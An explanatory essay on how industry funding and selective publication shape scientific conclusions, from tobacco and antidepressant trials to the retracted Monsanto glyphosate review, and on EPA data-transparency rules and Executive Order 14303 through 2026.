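*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of research on secondhand smoke, published from 1980 to 1995. Reviewers writing at about the same time could read the same studies, so differences in experimental design can hardly explain their disagreement. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted reviewers as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

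| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry affiliation | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known affiliation | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Tobacco industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion after adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year. The adjusted odds ratio was 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported this as "88 times more likely," which is wrong because odds ratios approximate relative risks only for rare outcomes, and this outcome was common. Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

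A sevenfold difference is still large, but it does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence. Either way, a doctor reading the literature got a distorted picture. Industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 percent of the reviews but 74 percent of those that found no harm, and three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding.

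### Drug trials

The effect is smaller in medicine, where trials follow written protocols and regulators check many of them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Lundh and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval |
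|---|---|---|
| Results favor the product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Sloppy work therefore does not explain why their results differ, and a reader who checks only those measures will miss the cause.

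Some of the effect probably has an innocent explanation, because companies know a lot about a drug before they pay for a large trial and drop the ones that look weak. That cannot explain the findings of *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006), which examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. The overall outcome favored the sponsor's drug in 90 percent of the company-sponsored trials. Two drugs cannot each be better than the other for the same patients at the same doses, so the sponsors must have gained an advantage, perhaps by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or by stressing the measurements on which their own did best.

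Companies also choose what to publish. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared journal articles with the files of the FDA, which held all 74 trials that companies had registered for 12 antidepressants. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, the companies left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and published three as failures. As a result, 94 percent of the trials in the journals appeared successful, while the FDA had judged 51 percent of all the registered trials positive.

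### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, which is used in hard polycarbonate plastic and the lining of many food cans, weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A* (Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes, 2005) collected 115 low-dose animal studies published by the end of 2004.

| Funding | Studies | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 104 | 94 (90%) |
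| Chemical industry | 11 | 0 |

If funding were unrelated to the findings, all 11 industry studies would fall among the 21 negative ones less than once in a billion times. This rules out chance, but it doesn't rule out more plausible alternatives to bias.

One alternative explanation is the choice of animals. Several of the negative studies used a strain of rat that responds poorly to estrogen, so it was unlikely to respond to a chemical that only weakly imitates it. Vom Saal and Hughes made this criticism themselves. It explains some of the negative results, but not all. In 1999, two industry-funded teams tried to repeat vom Saal's finding that low doses enlarged the prostate in mice, using his strain and doses, and found no such effect.

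Vom Saal and Hughes replied that those experiments could not have detected an effect, because both teams had also given some mice a low dose of diethylstilbestrol, a powerful synthetic estrogen, and it had no effect either. This objection is better than most, since a test that misses a known estrogen is weak evidence that a suspected one is harmless. But the belief that such a low dose should enlarge the prostate came largely from vom Saal's laboratory, so the objection has the same circularity that Collins described among Weber's critics.

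The two groups of studies also followed different standards. Industry laboratories usually worked to official guidelines, with many animals, strict record-keeping and traditional measurements such as organ weights and tumors. University laboratories often used fewer animals and looked for subtler changes in the brain, behavior or hormones. The guideline studies could miss effects that the guidelines did not require laboratories to measure. The university studies tested more outcomes, so they were more likely to produce false positives. Counting studies also gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. It can also miss null results, because academics who find no effect may not publish.

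A later US government project, CLARITY-BPA, removed several of these differences. An FDA laboratory raised thousands of rats for a guideline study, with daily doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. University scientists received animals or tissue from the same program without knowing each rat's dose. In 2018 the FDA reported minimal effects. It found an increase in breast cancers at the lowest dose but discounted it because higher doses had not produced it. Several university teams reported changes at low doses and argued that the effects of hormones often don't increase steadily with dose.

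The disagreement persisted when public money paid for both sides. This is good evidence that part of the gap vom Saal and Hughes found came from the choice of measurements and the rule that harm must rise with dose. It does not rule out sponsor bias in the industry studies, since a sponsor can choose a guideline because it leaves out measurements that could count against its product.

Regulators have also disagreed about bisphenol A. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, because of changes in the immune cells of mice. Germany's risk assessment institute considered 200 nanograms safe. The FDA concluded in 2018 that the chemical's authorized uses were still safe, but the European Union banned it from most food packaging in 2024.

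### Misleading people with honest studies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* uses a computer model of selective sharing to show that a sponsor does not need to influence any scientist.

The scientists in the model choose between two actions, which could be two medical treatments. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B is a little better, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A by that amount. Each scientist begins with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who think B is better try it a set number of times, and all the scientists update their beliefs using their own results and their neighbors'. Policymakers start out doubting B, run no experiments, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

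Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If *p* is B's success rate should it be the better action, a study changes the odds that B is better as follows:

new odds = old odds × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]^(successes − failures).

Suppose *p* is 60 percent, so the bracketed term equals 1.5, and a policymaker begins with 25 percent confidence in B. A study with six successes and four failures raises that confidence to 43 percent, while one with four successes and six failures lowers it to 13 percent.

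Although B is better, about 17 percent of ten-trial studies will show success in fewer than half their trials. Under 2 percent of 100-trial studies will. The propagandist's supply of misleading studies therefore depends on the size of the studies and the number of scientists running them. Assuming every scientist is testing B, the table shows how many scientists a policymaker must listen to before the scientists' evidence outweighs the propagandist's on average.

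| B's success rate | Scientists | Trials per study | Misleading studies per round | Scientists to listen to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 60% | 100 | 10 | 16.6 | 24 |
| 60% | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 5.2 | 16 |

An official who has time to hear from only ten scientists is worse off when there are more scientists, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to use. A long scientific debate can also make matters worse. Slow agreement often helps scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer, but when the propagandist is winning, each additional round moves policymakers further from the truth.

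The model also covers a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the convenient ones, as the antidepressant makers largely did. This propagandist does best by dividing the work into tiny studies. When B succeeds 60 percent of the time, 1,000 trials reported as separate studies yield about 400 failures that the propagandist can publish. Reported as a single study, the same trials would almost certainly favor B, leaving nothing to publicize. Sharing other people's results is often more effective, costs less, and is harder to detect.

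A journalist with no such motive can have a similar but weaker effect. In another version of the model, a journalist presents one result from each side in every round, as American broadcasting rules on balance encouraged until 1987. The policymakers still reach the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had picked results at random.

### What the model leaves out

The policymakers in the model trust the propagandist as much as any scientist and don't consider that evidence may have been withheld. Real officials often know who is paying, and can discount the evidence or ask for the missing studies. The main version of the model also lets policymakers count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Without this double counting, the propagandist has less influence, particularly over policymakers who consult many scientists. The published averages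 exclude runs in which the scientists settled on the worse action, which were up to 10 percent of the total.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner claim that their results, together with the historical record, give strong reasons to think the tobacco campaign helped delay regulation. But their model leaves out smokers, addiction and political donations, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from selective sharing. Showing that would require evidence about what particular officials read and believed.

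### Funding the convenient method

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) described an even subtler approach in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. Scientists choose their methods for their own reasons, and some methods happen to give results that suit a company. If the company funds scientists who already use those methods, they publish more, run larger studies and train more students. The field shifts toward the company's view even though nobody has changed their mind or broken a rule.

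Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Doctors hoped that these drugs would prevent sudden death after a heart attack, and company-funded studies found that they made the heartbeat more regular. In a US government-funded trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The earlier studies were accurate about heartbeats, but the companies had funded researchers who measured the wrong outcome.

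Sponsors can choose topics in the same way. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway report that the tobacco companies' research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who studied asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but good research on it also helped the companies argue that cigarettes were only one of many possible causes. Disclosure is a poor defense against selective funding, because each scientist can honestly declare that the sponsor had no influence on the work. Public funding for the questions that companies avoid is a better defense, and is how the heart drug trial came about.

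### A review that Monsanto helped write

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under expected conditions of use.

Lawyers for people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, later obtained Monsanto's internal emails, which became public in 2017. In a 2015 email, an employee proposed "keeping the cost down" on a new paper by having Monsanto write it and outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak." The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting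 revealed in court* (2025).

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the review thanked company scientists by name for their "scientific support." Williams's employer, New York Medical College, found no evidence in 2017 that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. But readers could not tell from an acknowledgment of support that company staff drafted the text. The 2015 email is strong evidence that they did, because the employee was making a practical suggestion to colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent the precedent, though the email does not show how much each person wrote.

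Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Oreskes then traced the review's influence in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). They report that the review ranks among the most cited 0.1 percent of papers on glyphosate, and that most papers citing it do not mention its origins. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand went on citing it without a warning after 2017. Wikipedia editors who tried to add a warning had their notes removed, partly because nobody had retracted the paper. These findings show how widely the review circulated, but they do not show that any regulator would have decided differently without it.

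Ghostwriting also makes the funding effect harder to measure. If researchers sort papers by declared sponsor, they count a review that a company secretly wrote as independent, which makes sponsored and independent papers look more alike than they are. Barnes and Bero partly avoided this by looking for tobacco ties that authors had not declared.

### The retraction and the call to reverse it

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said no one had ever brought him a complaint about it before. He retracted it that November, citing "serious ethical concerns regarding the independence and accountability of the authors," according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). His notice gave several grounds:

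- **Authorship.** Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without credit as authors.
- **Payment.** Monsanto may have paid the named authors without the paper disclosing it.
- **Evidence.** The conclusions about cancer rested only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other long-term animal studies existed by 1999.
- **Silence.** Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to the editor's questions.

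Van den Berg added that he was taking no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

In July 2026, a letter with 66 signers, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues), described the retraction as censorship and asked the journal to reverse it. Its best argument concerns the missing studies. They belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and the 2000 review had disclosed that they were unavailable. Regulators who later saw all the studies reached conclusions similar to the review's.

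This answers much of the third ground but not the first two. A journal can reasonably withdraw a paper whose authors misled the journal about who wrote it, even if every sentence is true, because readers relied on the named authors to judge how far to trust a summary of unpublished data. The signers reply that earlier inquiries had dismissed the ghostwriting claims, and that Europe's food safety regulator had found the declaration of interests clear.

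The signers also object that a foundation with links to litigation against companies paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. That is fair to disclose, but the emails are public, so anyone can check the work. The signers have interests too. Four work for Exponent, the consulting firm that defended the beryllium industry, and a fifth has retired from the firm. Another signer is Helmut Greim, whose 2015 review they cite as support.

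Greim's review is also under investigation, along with a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. The 2015 email had suggested all three men as possible names for the proposed paper. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Kirkland denies any ghostwriting and that one of Greim's coauthors stands by their work. Unlike the review of 2000, the Greim paper listed a Monsanto employee as a coauthor. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction of the 2000 review.

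### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

None of this settles whether glyphosate is dangerous. Retracting a review doesn't change the experiments it summarized, and a paper ghostwritten by a company could still be correct.

In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans." In 2017 the EPA concluded that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic," and regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan have taken similar positions. According to EPA's *Glyphosate*, the cancer agency asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA considers people's actual exposures. This explains some of the disagreement, but the EPA's conclusion is also a judgment about the chemical itself, so the two bodies must have weighed the evidence differently too.

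Studies of people have had mixed results. *Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study* (Andreotti et al., 2018) followed more than 54,000 pesticide applicators. The heaviest users had 0.87 times the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of those who had never used glyphosate (95 percent interval 0.64 to 1.20). *Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled the most exposed groups from six studies, including the Agricultural Health Study, and found a relative risk of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75). An increase of that size deserves attention, but bias or another exposure on farms could explain it.

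Researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three reviews of glyphosate in November 2026. The reviews found strong evidence of cancer in animals and less consistent evidence in people, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026), a press release from a group that wants stricter pesticide rules. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), a critical blog post, points out that the reviews contain no new data and argues that the existing data show little sign of a link. The reviews come from a department led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who once helped represent plaintiffs suing Monsanto. Anyone who distrusts Monsanto's review because of its sponsor has reason to read these with some care too, though government scientists who sign their own work are easier to hold to account than ghostwriters.

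The EPA's position on glyphosate is formally unsettled. A federal appeals court threw out the health part of its decision in 2022, and the agency withdrew the rest. It says the retraction of the 2000 review does not affect its assessment, because it does not rely directly on review articles and has examined more than 6,000 individual studies. That is a good reason to think the review did not determine the agency's conclusion. In August 2026 the agency published the list of studies it had found for a new assessment and invited the public to suggest others. It asked people to supply each study's underlying data or explain how to obtain them (EPA, 2026). The agency had planned to finish in late 2026, but Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported in September that it expected to finish early in 2027.

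In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Roundup's maker and blocked thousands of lawsuits over its failure to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). The case was about whether companies can be liable under state law for a missing warning, so the ruling is not evidence about whether the chemical causes cancer. The ruling makes the EPA's judgment more important, and it may make the next ghostwritten paper harder to find, since the emails about this one came out through a lawsuit.

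### The comparison with AI companies

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, found that many AI researchers at four leading universities had received funding from technology companies, and compared this to tobacco industry funding. They did not show that the money had changed anyone's results. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can delay protection, as it did with tobacco, and recommend rules that require companies to produce evidence.

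The comparison between tobacco and AI has limits. By 1964 researchers had counted deaths from smoking, but many of the harms people fear from AI have not happened, so doubt about them need not be manufactured. Leading AI companies also warn publicly that their technology could be dangerous, which cigarette makers did not do. And AI may bring large benefits, which a needless rule could reduce.

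## Data transparency as a condition for regulation, 2014 to 2026

The Shelby Amendment did not cover older grants, so it could not force Harvard to release the records of the Six Cities study of air pollution. In 2014 House Republicans instead proposed to stop the EPA from basing regulations on any study whose data outsiders could not check. Researchers would still have been able to keep their records confidential.

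The *Secret Science Reform Act of 2014* would have barred the EPA from issuing a regulation or assessment unless all the science behind it was online, in enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Democrats on the House Science Committee published letters of opposition or concern from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the American Statistical Association and other groups. The House passed the bill in 2014 and a new version in 2015, but the Senate passed neither.

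Its successor, the *Honest and Open New EPA Science Treatment Act of 2017*, or HONEST Act, made a concession to privacy by letting the EPA black out sensitive information and show it only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. The House passed it on March 29, 2017, with three Democrats in favor. According to ProPublica, it went to a Senate committee the next day, and it never became law.

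The two sides disagreed about what the bills would cost. According to E&E News' *GOP looks to skirt hefty price tag for ‘secret science’ bill*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2015 that the EPA would at first need $250 million a year to comply. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record (2017), a supporter answered that the cost was "negligible" because the EPA would only have to use public science, not publish it. The Congressional Budget Office then estimated that the HONEST Act would cost from a few million dollars to more than $100 million a year, depending on how much data the EPA chose to make available.

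EPA officials told the budget office that they would spend very little on carrying out the HONEST Act. If they spent so little, the office concluded, the bill "would significantly reduce the number of studies" the agency relied on (quoted in Marketplace's *Critics say HONEST Act undercuts EPA’s use of science*, 2017). The bill could therefore be cheap, as its supporters said, but only if the EPA gave up much of its evidence. EPA staff had estimated a cost of more than $250 million a year, at $10,000 to $30,000 for most studies and close to $1 million for some. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Administrator Pruitt Ignores EPA Staff Analysis of HONEST Act Costs* says the office of Scott Pruitt, who then led the EPA, never passed that estimate on.

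### The replication crisis reaches the EPA

On April 30, 2018, the EPA proposed a regulation much like the bills. It covered dose-response studies, which show how harm changes with exposure. If such a study was "pivotal" to a major regulation, its data would have to be public unless the EPA's administrator granted an exemption.

The agency cited the replication crisis, the discovery that many published studies give different results when other scientists repeat them. In the best-known test, reported in 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments. About 97 percent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36 percent of the repeats.

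Public data would solve only part of this problem. The National Academies define reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data, and replicating it as finding it again in new data. If a study of 500 people finds an effect by chance, anyone who reanalyzes its records will find the same effect. Access to data can expose programming errors and fragile statistical choices, but the psychologists' failures to replicate came from new experiments. The EPA first wrote "replicate" in the proposal and later changed it to "reanalyze."

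Findings from confidential data can also be replicated. In 2017, Qian Di and colleagues at Harvard found that death rates among about 61 million Medicare patients were 7.3 percent higher for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, almost exactly the increase that the American Cancer Society study had found in 1995. The earlier result is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although both studies could share a bias.

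Like supporters of the Shelby Amendment, supporters of the proposal argued that evidence should be checkable. They added that trust in a researcher's reputation is a poor substitute for checking. They were also right that voluntary sharing was unreliable. EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), the final version of the regulation, cited a study of 1,072 articles in journals with data-sharing policies. On average, 35 percent of a journal's articles had data available. Another team obtained the data and code for only 44 percent of 204 computational papers in *Science*, a journal that required authors to share them.

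The agency used these figures to show that it could not leave transparency to the journals. But the figures also show how much published research a strict rule would have excluded, most of it for reasons unrelated to whether the findings were right.

The editors of *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell*, the PLOS journals and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* objected to the EPA's proposal in a joint statement that spring. The EPA had cited journals' data-sharing policies to support the proposal. The editors wanted researchers to share data, but their policies allowed exceptions, for example to protect patients' privacy. They wrote that ignoring relevant studies for failing a rigid transparency test would lead to worse decisions.

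John Ioannidis was a more surprising opponent. His 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* had done much to start the discussion of the replication crisis, and he had campaigned for open data for years. In a 2018 editorial in *PLOS Medicine*, he supported openness in future research but opposed discarding past studies. He noted that none of the 268 biomedical papers in one sample had shared all its raw data, and warned that the proposal would practically eliminate science from the EPA's decisions.

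That was an exaggeration, since the administrator could have exempted important studies. But his main point was sound, because missing data are a reason to be less certain of a result, and an agency that discards the study knows even less.

### A confidential study under the 2021 rule

In March 2020 the EPA asked for comments on whether to use pivotal studies only if outsiders could check their data, at least through restricted access, or instead to give more weight to studies that met this condition. It chose the second option. The final rule, published on January 6, 2021, two weeks before the end of President Trump's first term, did not automatically exclude any study.

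Suppose researchers had linked a pollutant to heart attacks using hospital records that they had promised to keep confidential. The EPA would have handled their study in stages:

- **Does the pollutant cause harm?** The agency would have considered the study on its quality and relevance, whether or not the data were available.
- **How much harm does each dose cause?** If the study was pivotal to this estimate, the agency would have checked whether independent experts could reanalyze the records.
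- **Experts could get access.** A secure computer system or a signed agreement was enough. The study would have received "greater consideration," just as if its data were public.
- **Experts could not get access.** The study would have received "lesser consideration," and the EPA would have had to explain why, unless the administrator exempted it.

The Medicare study would probably have qualified for greater consideration, because other researchers can apply to the government for the same records. The Six Cities study could have qualified for an exemption on several grounds, since its data were old, privacy rules protected them, and an independent team had already reanalyzed them. But under the rule the administrator "may" grant an exemption, and so could also refuse one.

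The rule also did not specify how much less weight a confidential study would get. Suppose a large confidential study found that a pollutant raises the death rate by 8 percent, while a small public one found 2 percent. If the large study deserved four times the weight, the combined estimate would be 6.8 percent. Halving its weight would reduce the estimate to 6 percent, and ignoring it would reduce the estimate to 2 percent. An administrator who disliked a regulation could therefore have weakened the case for it without finding any error in the evidence.

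Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, defended the rule by saying that the EPA could arrange independent checks "and still protect confidential and personal information" (The Washington Times, 2021). The rule allowed for this, which was an improvement on the bills. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) was not satisfied. Its *EPA Issues Final Rule on Scientific Research* describes earlier warnings from the AAMC and other science groups that the rule would undermine peer review.

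The rule failed over the EPA's legal authority to issue it. The agency had relied on its "housekeeping" authority, the power to organize its own internal affairs. The Environmental Defense Fund and others sued on January 11. On January 27, a federal court in Montana held that the rule was substantive, because deciding how to weigh evidence affects outcomes as well as procedure, and delayed its effective date to February 5. The EPA, by then under President Biden, asked the court to vacate the rule, and the court did so on February 1, so the rule never legally took effect. The court did not decide whether it was good science policy.

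### Executive Order 14303

Trump returned to the subject in his second term with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which he signed on May 23, 2025. The order applies to every federal agency and says, without citing a source, that a majority of researchers believe science faces a "reproducibility crisis." In a 2016 survey by *Nature*, 52 percent of 1,576 researchers saw a significant crisis, but they had chosen to respond, so they may have been more worried than most.

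The order defines gold standard science by nine tenets. Research should be reproducible, transparent, collaborative and interdisciplinary, free of conflicts of interest, and subject to unbiased peer review. Researchers should report errors and uncertainty, question their findings and assumptions, test falsifiable hypotheses, and treat negative results as useful.

Few scientists would object to these tenets as aims, but they are hard to apply as requirements for individual studies. For example, nobody can repeat a study of people who breathed the smoke from a particular fire. Taken literally, the last tenet would rule out manufacturers' tests of their own pesticides, which the law requires the EPA to consider. The order does not specify how many tenets a study must meet.

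Its more specific instructions concern data, evidence and enforcement:

- **Release.** Agencies must publish the data, analyses and models behind influential scientific information, as far as practicable. This covers only material in the agency's possession.
- **Exceptions.** Agencies need not publish what the law prohibits, or what their policies protect as national security information, sensitive personal information or business secrets. They may also withhold the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets.
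- **Weight of evidence.** Employees must judge each study by its quality and relevance. They must at least consider its design, fitness for purpose, replicability and peer review, and the "transparency and reliability of data."
- **Enforcement.** A senior appointee chosen by the agency head oversees investigations of alleged violations and can have scientific information corrected. The appointee can also refer employees for discipline if they have broken other agency rules.

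The duty to release data covers only what the agency holds, so the order does not require Harvard to hand over anything. It also does not ban studies that use confidential data or automatically give them less weight. On its face, the order is therefore milder than the 2021 rule.

| | A study whose data outsiders cannot check | Exceptions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HONEST Act, 2017 | The EPA could not rely on it | Confidentiality agreements for sensitive details | It stalled in the Senate |
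| EPA proposal, 2018 | The EPA could not use it as a pivotal study | The administrator could exempt it | The EPA adopted a weaker version |
| EPA rule, 2021 | It got less weight in dose-response estimates | Restricted access counted, and the administrator could exempt a study | A court vacated it |
| Executive Order 14303, 2025 | Its lack of transparency could count against its quality | The White House budget office can waive requirements | It remains in force |

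The order goes further than the 2021 rule in one respect. The rule limited its penalty for confidential studies to dose-response estimates and listed nine factors for deciding how much weight such a study still deserved. The order makes transparency relevant at every stage and sets no limit on how much it can count. In September 2025 the EPA proposed adding the order's definition of weight of evidence to its procedures for judging the risks of chemicals already on the market. This would make the definition more durable, because the next president could revoke the order.

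Defenders, including the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, present the tenets as a return to ordinary scientific standards. The text gives this claim some support, since it tells agencies to protect employees with dissenting views and excludes honest error and differences of opinion from its definition of misconduct.

Critics worry most about enforcement. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science and is one of the best-known advocates of open data, wrote an article against the order in *The Guardian* with two Nobel laureates and three others. They objected to letting political appointees judge and correct scientific work. This is a serious problem even if most appointees act in good faith, because an agency's leaders usually have a stake in what its scientists conclude.

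The order also gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. That July, the Energy Department published a report by five critics of mainstream climate science. Opponents of the report could not sue under the order's requirement for unbiased review, so they sued under a 1972 law on advisory committees.

### What the EPA has reported

The White House requires agencies to report each year on carrying out the order. The EPA published its first report on January 29, 2026. It matches each of the nine tenets with things the agency already did, such as a peer review policy from 1993, a data standards policy from 2007 and ethics training for new employees. If those policies meet the gold standard, the agency was following much of it before the order. The report mentions only briefly that the agency has put selected data in a secure enclave, a protected system for working with private records.

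The second report covers August 2025 through January 2026 and lists eleven activities. Three renew the charters of existing advisory committees, and another is a pilot program that uses satellites and artificial intelligence to track farming practices near Chesapeake Bay. The EPA connects nine of the eleven activities with collaboration but only three with reproducibility. It connects only the new fluoride assessment with skepticism, falsifiable hypotheses or negative results.

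The agency was still developing its measures of success and its general training at the end of that period. Neither report gives the share of studies behind recent regulations whose data outsiders can check, or how many of those studies anyone has reanalyzed. The EPA also does not report how often it has given a study less weight because its data were confidential, or how often a senior appointee has corrected scientific work. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell whether the order has improved the agency's science, made it worse, or only improved its documentation.

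### Taking the dollar value off clean air

On January 9, 2026, the EPA adopted new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines (*New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines*, 2026). Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles and ozone. For decades the EPA had estimated the dollar value of the health benefits of reducing such pollution. In its economic analysis of the turbine rule, the EPA (2026) said it would stop making these estimates until it was confident enough in its models.

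To make such an estimate, analysts predict how a rule will change emissions, how those changes will affect the air people breathe, and how many deaths and illnesses the rule will prevent. They then put a value on the reduced risk. If people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, then 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

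The EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision." It objected particularly to its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by an average national benefit per ton, because a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. It also said the benefits of cleaning air that already meets national standards were especially uncertain.

Economists who have long worked with these methods replied in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had published ranges as well as single figures for decades and had tested how its results changed under other assumptions. White House guidance from 2003 tells agencies to report the full distribution of likely benefits and costs. The national standards are policy decisions about acceptable risk, so meeting them does not mean cleaner air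 would bring no further benefit.

The EPA's concern about averages per ton was reasonable, and a range can also create false confidence. A range that reflects only the size of the health studies leaves out the doubt about whether fine particles or some other pollutant caused the deaths. But this is a reason to publish a wider range. Executive Order 14303 itself requires employees to document uncertainty, including how it passes through a model.

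Dropping the estimate also discards other information, as a hypothetical example shows. Three rules each cost $50 million and remove 1,000 tons of pollution, but different numbers of people live downwind. Each prevented death counts as a $10 million benefit.

| | Deaths prevented | Health benefit | Compared with the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 8 to 40 | $80 million to $400 million | Higher across the whole range |
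| Rule B | 1 to 20 | $10 million to $200 million | Could be higher or lower |
| Rule C | 0 to 3 | $0 to $30 million | Lower across the whole range |

All three ranges are wide, but an official can still approve Rule A and reject Rule C without knowing the exact number of deaths. For Rule B, the range shows that better evidence could change the decision. An analysis that gave only costs and tons would make the three rules look identical. It would also hide the differences between places that the EPA complained about, because it would count every ton the same wherever the pollution landed.

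The agency was less cautious about costs. It estimated that the stricter parts of the turbine rule would cost $19.4 million over eight years, and that looser limits for some efficient turbines would save $53.2 million to $106 million. These figures depend on guesses about future gas prices and how many turbines companies will build. For some turbines, the agency also used the price of a more expensive control than the rule requires, because it lacked data on the cheaper one. It acknowledged these problems but still published the dollar figures.

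E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reported that the agency had estimated up to $670 million in health benefits for its 2024 turbine proposal. That figure does not apply to the final rule, which was weaker and had no such estimate. The agency's yearly figures through 2032 indicate that the final rule could reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by a total of about 765 tons or increase them by about 220. The missing estimate might therefore have shown that the rule's effect on health was small or even harmful.

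Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* quoted an EPA spokesperson who said that "not monetizing does not equal not considering" the effect on health. That is legally true, and the Clean Air Act does not let the agency set national air quality standards by weighing costs against benefits. But when the public debate is about dollars, people can easily mistake a health benefit with no dollar value assigned for one worth nothing. The Clean Air Task Force and three other environmental groups have petitioned the agency to reconsider the turbine rule and strengthen it.

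Outside analysts have continued to publish such estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, put the lost air quality benefits of repealing vehicle and power plant standards at about $780 billion. An estimate that large deserves careful checking, which is easier when the government publishes its own.

### Other ways to check a study

A regulator does not have to choose between publishing medical records and trusting whoever holds them. Several other methods catch different problems.

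| | Can find calculation errors | Discourages hunting for a convenient result | Protects participants | Works for old studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Yes | No | Poorly | If the data survive |
| Secure data center | Yes | Only with a plan fixed in advance | Well | If the data survive |
| Independent reanalysis | Yes | If both sides accept the plan first | Well | If the data survive |
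| Preregistration | No | Yes | No effect | No |

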